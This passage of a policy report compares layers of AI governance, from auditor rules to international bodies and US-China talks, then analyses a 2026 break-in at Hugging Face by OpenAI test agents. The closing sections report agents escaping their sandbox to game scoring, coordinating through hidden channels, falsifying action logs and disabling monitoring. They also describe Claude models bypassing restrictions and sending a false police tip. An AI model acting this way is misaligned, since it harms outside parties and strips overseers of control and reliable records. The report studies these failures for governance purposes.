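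American bills call similar bodies independent verification organizations. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require companies to retain one if they have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The organization could examine unredacted records at any time and would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order. The government would have the authority to act and would rely on the organization's expertise, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on INPO when the two worked at their best.

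The bill's standard is less demanding than it sounds because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither is easy to measure, so an auditor impressed by a model's possible medical benefits could accept considerable danger.

No American law yet fully establishes such a system. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Virginia's legislature considered licensing them, then passed a law in 2026 that only directs a commission to study the idea. According to Trahan, California will soon certify evaluators who work with frontier developers.

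A well-known danger is that developers will choose the most lenient auditor. Suppose that each licensed auditor independently has a 30% chance of approving an unsafe model. If the government assigns one auditor, an unsafe model passes 30% of the time. If the developer can try three and keep the best answer, it passes 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and with five auditors 83%. Independent layers of review reduce risk if a model must pass all of them, but increase it if passing one is enough. Auditors who want repeat business may also become more lenient even if developers don't shop around.

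An experiment with pollution audits suggests a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A judgement about a new AI model is much harder to recheck than a chimney reading, but a regulator could copy how the auditors were assigned and paid.

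The FRONTIER Act's main response is weaker. A congressional watchdog would report each year on whether the auditors were independent of the industry. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) also describes broad immunity from lawsuits for licensed auditors, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Immunity might attract more firms to a risky business, but it would also reduce the legal risk of careless approvals, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be the main deterrent.

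### Who keeps the power to make rules

The test that separates nesting from hierarchy gives different results for developers and for the governments beneath a larger one.

| Lower unit | Makes its own rules? | Can refuse the level above? | Helps design the level above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under SB 53 | Yes, on ten required subjects | It must publish and report, but no official can rewrite its framework | It can lobby, and the law builds on existing company policies |
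| Developer under the EU code | Yes, within detailed requirements | It can refuse the code but not the Act | It could comment on drafts of the code |
| State under the FRONTIER Act as introduced | Not in the three areas | No | Through its members of Congress |
| State under Trahan's federal floor | Yes, if its rules are more protective | It cannot go below the floor | Through its members of Congress |
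| EU member state under the AI Act | Generally not for these models | No | Yes, national governments negotiated the Act |

From a developer's point of view, SB 53 is the most nested of these arrangements, but it is also among the least able to stop a dangerous developer. The EU's system gives developers less freedom and the regulator more power. Limiting a company's freedom in this way is easier to justify than limiting the freedom of a state that wants stricter rules, because a company's decisions can harm people outside it.

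Federal minimum standards, combined with a power to halt dangerous models, would let states add protections and let a national regulator act if a state or an auditor failed. The federal rules would also need to cover enough developers. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but does not appear to let them lower it. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below the American thresholds and barely above the European one. California reviews its definitions yearly, and the European Commission can change its threshold or designate a particular model.

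### How a local law reaches a distant developer

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, not by where the company is headquartered. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, and requires those based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Because training a separate model for each jurisdiction is expensive, one large market's rules can change a model that people use everywhere.

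This influence depends on access to customers, as the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol did. It works well on companies that want to sell in California and Europe, including most of the leading American ones. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, so a state may also be willing to take a powerful developer to court. But California and Brussels have no market access to withhold from a developer that sells only in China, or that keeps its strongest model for its own use in a country without such laws.

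## International bodies for AI

A developer beyond the reach of American and European law answers only to its own government. Other countries can influence it only through an agreement with that government, and by late 2026 they had set up several international bodies where they could seek one. None of these bodies could inspect a developer without consent or order it to stop.

### The top layer in late 2026

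| Body | What it can do | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Publish declarations and collect voluntary pledges | Varies; the United States and Britain refused to sign the 2025 declaration |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compare testing methods and run joint tests | China |
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence once a year | The United States voted against its membership |
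| UN Global Dialogue | Bring governments together to talk | Open to all |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China | Coordinate standards and help poorer countries develop AI | Any government that declines to join |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Exchange views and send warnings | Every other country |

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific commitments. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own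 thresholds and can revise its framework, as Anthropic did.

Later summits focused less on safety. The Paris declaration of February 2025 was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI.

The network of institutes is the part of this layer that most clearly developed from the bottom up. Britain and the United States first set up national bodies to test advanced models, and other governments followed. In November 2024, ten founding members formed the network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members can learn from one another's tests, but membership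 does not give them a right to see a foreign company's models.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, may not tell governments what to do, and cover only non-military AI. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States among the two against. A shared assessment can still be valuable. In the Raymond Basin, the pumpers settled soon after a state agency gave all of them the same figures. But that agency could measure the water, while the UN panel cannot require developers to show it anything.

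China proposed an international AI organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as the headquarters. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, presents the organization as a contribution to a wider system centred on the UN. The report argues that no country can contain AI's risks alone or escape them, and that export controls have reduced the room for cooperation. A Cambridge researcher co-led the work, and its contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but nobody from a leading American developer.

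### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, the international proposal closest to real nesting. States would create an international AI organization to agree on minimum standards and audit whether each member had the laws, staff and powers to enforce them. Each certified state, rather than the organization, would license and inspect its own developers. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states the chips needed to train models.

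Under this scheme, states keep authority because they help write the minimum standards, can go beyond them, and can reject them if they accept the consequences. The organization would need auditors who understand regulation, and they would be easier to assemble than a global staff able to examine every frontier model.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground a plane. Other countries can act on its findings by restricting flights to their own airports. In 2015 the agency's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and later that year the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from adding services there. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined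 its airlines. The UN agency withdrew its warning in 2017, and the United States restored the rating in 2025.

The second model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies that assess their own members. Experts from other countries examine each jurisdiction, and the task force publishes lists of those with serious failings. Banks then treat business with a listed country as riskier and more expensive.

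The record of the Financial Action Task Force also shows two ways certification of AI regulators could fall short. In 2022 the task force reported that about three-quarters of jurisdictions had satisfactory laws, but that many used them poorly. A state could likewise pass an AI safety law without giving its regulator enough engineers. The task force also treats powerful members more gently. A 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, yet the country never appeared on either of the task force's lists of deficient jurisdictions. Auditors of AI regulation would face the same difficulty with the United States and China, the countries whose certification would matter most.

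The organization could not compel a state to join. It could only exclude that state's AI products from the markets of certified states. Suppose a country earns 40 units a year from selling AI products abroad, and lax rules are worth 15 units to it. If certified states buy a quarter of those exports, exclusion costs the country 10 units and it stays out, but if they buy half, exclusion costs 20 and it joins. The pressure to join therefore grows with membership, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. But a government that expects staying out to bring a military advantage worth 100 units will do so even if it loses all 40 units of export income.

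The restriction to civilian AI leaves another gap. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that a single model can both advance scientific research and help produce lethal effects. A government could therefore put its most dangerous project under the defence ministry and keep its certificate.

### What control of chips would add

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. Girish Sastry and colleagues therefore argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect, count and withhold computing power more easily than data or algorithms. An agreement to sell advanced chips only to certified states would deny other states an input they need to train frontier models, as well as a market.

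The United States already restricts chip sales to China on its own. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip China may buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in that effort.

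If he is right, chips will give certified states leverage for some years, but each use of that leverage gives China a stronger reason to do without foreign chips. It will also be hard to persuade China that a chip ban is a neutral penalty for poor safety when the United States already uses one to stay ahead.

### An agency with powers of its own

Some proposals go further and would give an international agency its own inspectors. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the power to inspect systems and require audits.

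The boldest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN in 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, and no government could have vetoed its own punishment. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its weapons programme while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949.

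The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed. When its inspectors find that a country has broken its commitments, the agency can report this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, are both permanent members, so an AI agency with the same design could discipline almost any country except them.

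### One centre or many?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, is the standard treatment of this choice. It draws on trade, environmental and security agreements, and finds that a central body has more political weight and avoids duplicated work. A central body also helps poorer countries, which can afford to send diplomats to one set of meetings but not to a dozen, and it stops governments and companies from taking each issue to whichever forum suits them.

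Central bodies are slow to create and change, and technology can develop faster than they adapt. Like climate treaties, they face a trade-off between strict rules and broad membership. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that the details of an institution's design matter a great deal, and that being locked into a bad central institution could be worse than having none.

More recent work often favours multiple centres of authority. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a "federalized, polycentric" system in which people, states and companies check one another and the most powerful AI systems, which the paper treats as actors in their own right. The proposal assumes liberal democracies with market economies and leaves authoritarian states for separate study. It may suit relations between the US federal government and California, but it does not cover China,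 the hardest international case.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI could hold limited governing authority. Rost observes that once subsidiarity has assigned a task to a higher body, the difficulty is to stop that body from taking on more. The same difficulty applies to an agency run by humans.

| Test | Central agency | Certification of states | Loose network of bodies |
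|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to create, but could act quickly once it had standing powers | A few states could start | Quick to start, slow to agree on anything demanding |
| Holdouts | Cannot work without the strongest states | Can start without them and penalize them | Has no answer to them |
| Capture | One valuable target | Strong states may escape bad ratings | Companies can favour the friendliest forum |
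| A single central mistake | Affects everyone | A bad minimum spreads, but states can exceed it | Stays local, though one gap may be enough for a catastrophe |

The usual argument for many centres is weakest in the last row, because separate rules don't protect the world from a single developer in the country with the worst rules. A central agency, however, would mislead every government at once if it approved an unsafe method of testing. Certification handles this conflict best, at least on paper, because it sets a common minimum and still lets national regulators run their own tests. They would have to run them, because if every state simply copied the minimum, a mistake in it would have the same effect as a mistake by a central agency.

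### Is AI harder to control than weapons were?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that no arrangement is likely to work, because AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were. The paper compares them on eight dimensions and finds AI worse placed on all of them:

- AI has enormous economic as well as military value.
- Its civilian and military uses cannot be separated.
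- Inspectors cannot observe software as they can a factory or enriched uranium.
- Leading in AI brings prestige, while chemical weapons bring disgrace.
- It is cheaper to enter the race.
- Nothing else can do the same job.
- Governments have years to act, where they once had decades.
- Economic and military pressures push in the same direction.

Three of these points, on value, civilian use and converging pressures, are largely the same. The shared point is still important, because a country that gave up frontier AI would lose much of an industry, whereas one that gave up nerve gas lost very little.

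The point about time is stronger now than when Dasdan made it. Dasdan relied on a survey that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI within about two decades. Less than a year later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automating AI research.

The comparison with earlier weapons exaggerates how well inspectors could see them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme for most of the next twenty years. That makes AI less of an exception, but it gives little reason for optimism, since the convention had no inspectors. Dasdan also calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", which is too strong for the largest training runs, because they need the chips and data centres that Sastry and colleagues thought governments could count. The description fits better for smaller runs that improve an existing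 model, and for finished models, which a developer can copy in moments.

Secret training runs are harder to catch when they are shorter. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 20% chance each month of detecting a secret run. A six-month run would escape detection 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and a three-month run 51% of the time. If a state gains 10 units from an undetected run and loses 5 if caught, it would lose about 1 unit on average by cheating with a six-month run but gain nearly 3 with a three-month run. An agreement that holds today could therefore fail because training became faster, unless inspectors improved at the same rate.

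Dasdan's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite long-running international talks about weapons. This is weak evidence about what rivals at peace can agree, because the two armies were already at war. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, disagrees with Dasdan, arguing that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats before out of an instinct for survival. Rivals did contain nuclear threats, but they could count each other's missiles from satellites. Asialink thinks that counting algorithms and working out what each can do is much harder.

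### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. The two governments are also the only small group with authority over those developers, since each can give orders to its own companies. They have begun to talk, but the talks have produced little so far.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, but Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that they signed nothing. In September they met in Washington and agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some analysts saw value in the working groups it set up. The governments described the deal in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation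 On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "Super Intelligence (SI) incidents" and a Chinese one about "AI incidents". The difference in wording may only reflect Trump's dislike of the term AI, but neither statement defines an incident.

Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release tests of advanced models before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention this exchange. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what they would have to report or what should follow a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared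 criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

A channel between two governments also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Such a channel also does not help third countries. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service in Australia, which is not a party to the arrangement.

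In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation. Bessent later described a firmer agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. AsiaOne reports no means of checking either. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

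PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes how the U.S. and Chinese governments each see the other as the problem. Their cooperation would therefore need a basis other than the trust shared by the fifteen neighbours who clear a ditch together. Dasdan, though pessimistic, suggests one by giving three reasons why even a country that expects to win the race should prefer joint restraint. A catastrophe would not spare the winner, nobody knows who the winner will be, and rivals can steal or rediscover whatever gives it the lead. Dasdan admits that these reasons would persuade only leaders who take the danger seriously. They also explain why a country might want an agreement, but not why it would keep one.

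The best precedent for international AI governance is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it in August 1967, during the Cold War, and most of the world eventually joined. This suggests that two rivals can form the core of a larger system. But the treaty mainly restrained other countries. It required the two superpowers only to negotiate in good faith about their own nuclear weapons, and both kept building more for years.

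A similar bargain may be the easiest to reach on AI. Neither government wants terrorists to obtain a model that could help design a pathogen, so both might agree to secure their strongest models against theft and to warn each other when one escapes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. The farmers of Gal Oya in Sri Lanka also built trust by starting small, but they had years to do it, and a failed task did them little harm.

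Limiting either country's own frontier development would be much harder and would require inspections that neither has offered to accept. Even if the two managed it, most of the people at risk would have had no part in the decision. Under McKean's rule, the other governments would still have a claim to take part. The money-laundering task force began with a small group of rich countries and brought in the rest later, on terms the founders had already set.

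## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform that developers use to share AI models and data. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack anyone. Many institutions responded, which makes it possible to compare how different layers of AI governance dealt with the same failure.

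### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a more capable prototype OpenAI never planned to release. The company had switched off some safeguards against hacking so the test would show the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without unrestricted internet access.

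Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Some of the agents’ tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

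The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out which answers to submit, but believed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained those answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check, so the attack resulted largely from a mistaken belief.

The agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private collections of its code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, though Hugging Face found no damage to anything else its customers use. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The failures did not stop the agents, which could quickly try something else.

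### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first known message between agents to 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the same service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' passwords and fixed the flaws they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

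OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not known about the message board or understood how much the agents were communicating. But staff had identified the board in June. The important facts apparently never reached OpenAI's top executives, whereas Peach Bottom's top executives received the warnings and did too little about them.

If each of the three warnings had an independent 50% chance of leading staff to stop the agents for good, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that none of them did. Bad luck could therefore explain the failures, but OpenAI's report suggests a shared cause. The company wrote that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

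OpenAI had also contributed to the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during training the company had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe.

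OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face and a week after they left, and it needed luck to do so. On 19 July other agents attacked OpenAI's own computers and set off an alert, and the investigation turned up passwords stolen from Hugging Face's users.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, tells Hugging Face and begins shutting down the tests |
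| 21 July | OpenAI goes public |
| 29 July | METR's investigation begins at OpenAI's offices |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organizations' systems during tests |
| 31 July | Leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| October | The European Commission demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
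| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations |

According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI contacted it about the attack. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. On 23 July, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the White House or cybersecurity agencies. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson later said that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when.

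Officials said the European Commission heard from OpenAI before the public did, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 2026). OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so the Commission could have had little more than a day's notice.

It is less clear when California's officials learned of the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been involved "since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. California's reporting law probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might count as deception of the developer, but doubted that it showed the increase in catastrophic risk that the law also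 requires. METR later found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, with small successes in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. This strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

Other developers had no power over OpenAI, but Fortune (2026) reports that executives elsewhere in the industry publicly demanded details within days. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own records, according to Faegre Drinker, and found the three intrusions it disclosed on 30 July. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed no similar escapes. The lack of disclosures is weak evidence of safety, since METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies, according to The Decoder.

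OpenAI may also have warned other developers through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential sharing agreement, but nothing public shows whether it did.

### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Because three people could not read all the material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

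This was far more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts. However, OpenAI set the scope and could remove anything that was not already public. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their findings.

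METR's agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, so METR could explain why the agents attacked but not why OpenAI took so long to notice. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings missed in May and June.

METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder. It did so about a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident and before the investigators had reported. INPO set up a similar arrangement for nuclear plants decades ago, but its inspectors did not need a new invitation after each failure.

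### California and Brussels respond

Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the whole community. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

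According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, a state with legal powers learned of at least 53 incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed, though the information still came from OpenAI.

The financial penalties look small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The state's other demands matter more. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices.

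Other American officials mostly asked questions. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states formed a coalition to demand answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one OpenAI had "released", but the prototype behind most of the attack was for internal use only. In Congress, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee and its leading Democrat requested a briefing in a letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

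The European Commission gained its power to enforce the AI Act on 2 August, three weeks after the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the Commission's AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough, so it sent both of them formal requests for information.

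Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Its investigators may have to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic failed to assess risks properly, because the Act's research exemption could otherwise protect the companies.

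### Cases that took months to surface

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia received no earlier warning even though it was a founding member of the international network of AI institutes.

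That spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. OpenAI eventually filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

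Anthropic made its own disclosure on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and ordinary internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

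One of Anthropic's cases involved no national border. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Borders can therefore explain only part of the delay. A developer has to notice what its agents have done before it can warn a foreign government. In each of these cases, somebody outside the company had already been affected. Hugging Face spread the news quickly because its security team caught the intrusion. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police depended much more on the developers.

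Small incidents are the safest to learn from, but they may take the longest to discover because the people affected have less reason to investigate. A treaty requiring governments to warn one another would not have helped Australia in June if OpenAI had not yet found the breach, though it could have stopped the company from waiting once it knew.

### How each layer performed

| Layer | Did it know? | Could it act? | Did it act in time? |
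|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff saw warnings from May but recognized the attack only on 20 July | Yes, it could stop the tests | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes, but not whose agents they were | Only on its own systems | Partly, after the agents had copied data |
| Other developers and the Forum | No public sign that they did before 16 July | They could ask questions and check their own models | No |
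| METR and Redwood | Only after the attack | They could investigate by invitation | No |
| California | The date is not public | It could issue subpoenas and sue | No |
| Federal government | The FBI heard from Hugging Face by 20 July | It could investigate, but had no AI law for halting a test | No |
| European Commission | By 21 July, from OpenAI | It could demand documents from 2 August | No |
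| International bodies | OpenAI had no duty to tell them | No | No |

Hugging Face did better than any of the institutions responsible for overseeing OpenAI. It had no authority over the company, but it was losing data and could see the attack on its own servers. Farmers at the end of a canal notice missing water for a similar reason, but they can see who took it, whereas Hugging Face could not tell where the agents came from.

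Supporters of layered governance can still find encouragement in this incident. Everyone survived the failure, and OpenAI published a detailed account that included its own mistakes. Anthropic searched for similar problems and found some. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Several authorities could act without waiting for one another, so if the research exemption stops the Commission, California can still pursue its case under different laws.

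But all of them acted afterwards, mostly on facts that came from OpenAI or the investigators it had invited. In the example of five developers, a regulator that learned only what the auditor chose to report added no protection. California's subpoena reduced the dependence on OpenAI and its investigators but did not end it. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called the FBI, so OpenAI's openness is also a poor guide to what developers do when nobody else has noticed a failure.

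It is too early to say how much the companies have learned. In October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The response to the break-in is therefore good evidence that outside layers of governance can force disclosure, but weak evidence that they can prevent further failures.

### Why survivable failures say little about irreversible ones

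People could largely contain the damage from the July break-in. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, and OpenAI could rebuild its systems and lock away the prototype. The agents also had a narrow goal and pursued it conspicuously. None of this would necessarily be true of a system that caused a global catastrophe.

A long run of harmless incidents would not rule out a future catastrophe. If each of 80 losses of control had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 45% chance that none of them did. This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and equally dangerous, but newer models may be more capable than the ones that failed before. It also leaves out undetected incidents.

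The break-in also does not show that a catastrophe was close. The agents were trying to pass a test, and breaking into a company's servers is very different from causing irreversible global harm. METR found that hundreds of agents could coordinate an attack that their developer did not notice for days, but it did not establish what those agents could have done with a more destructive goal or whether anyone could have stopped them.
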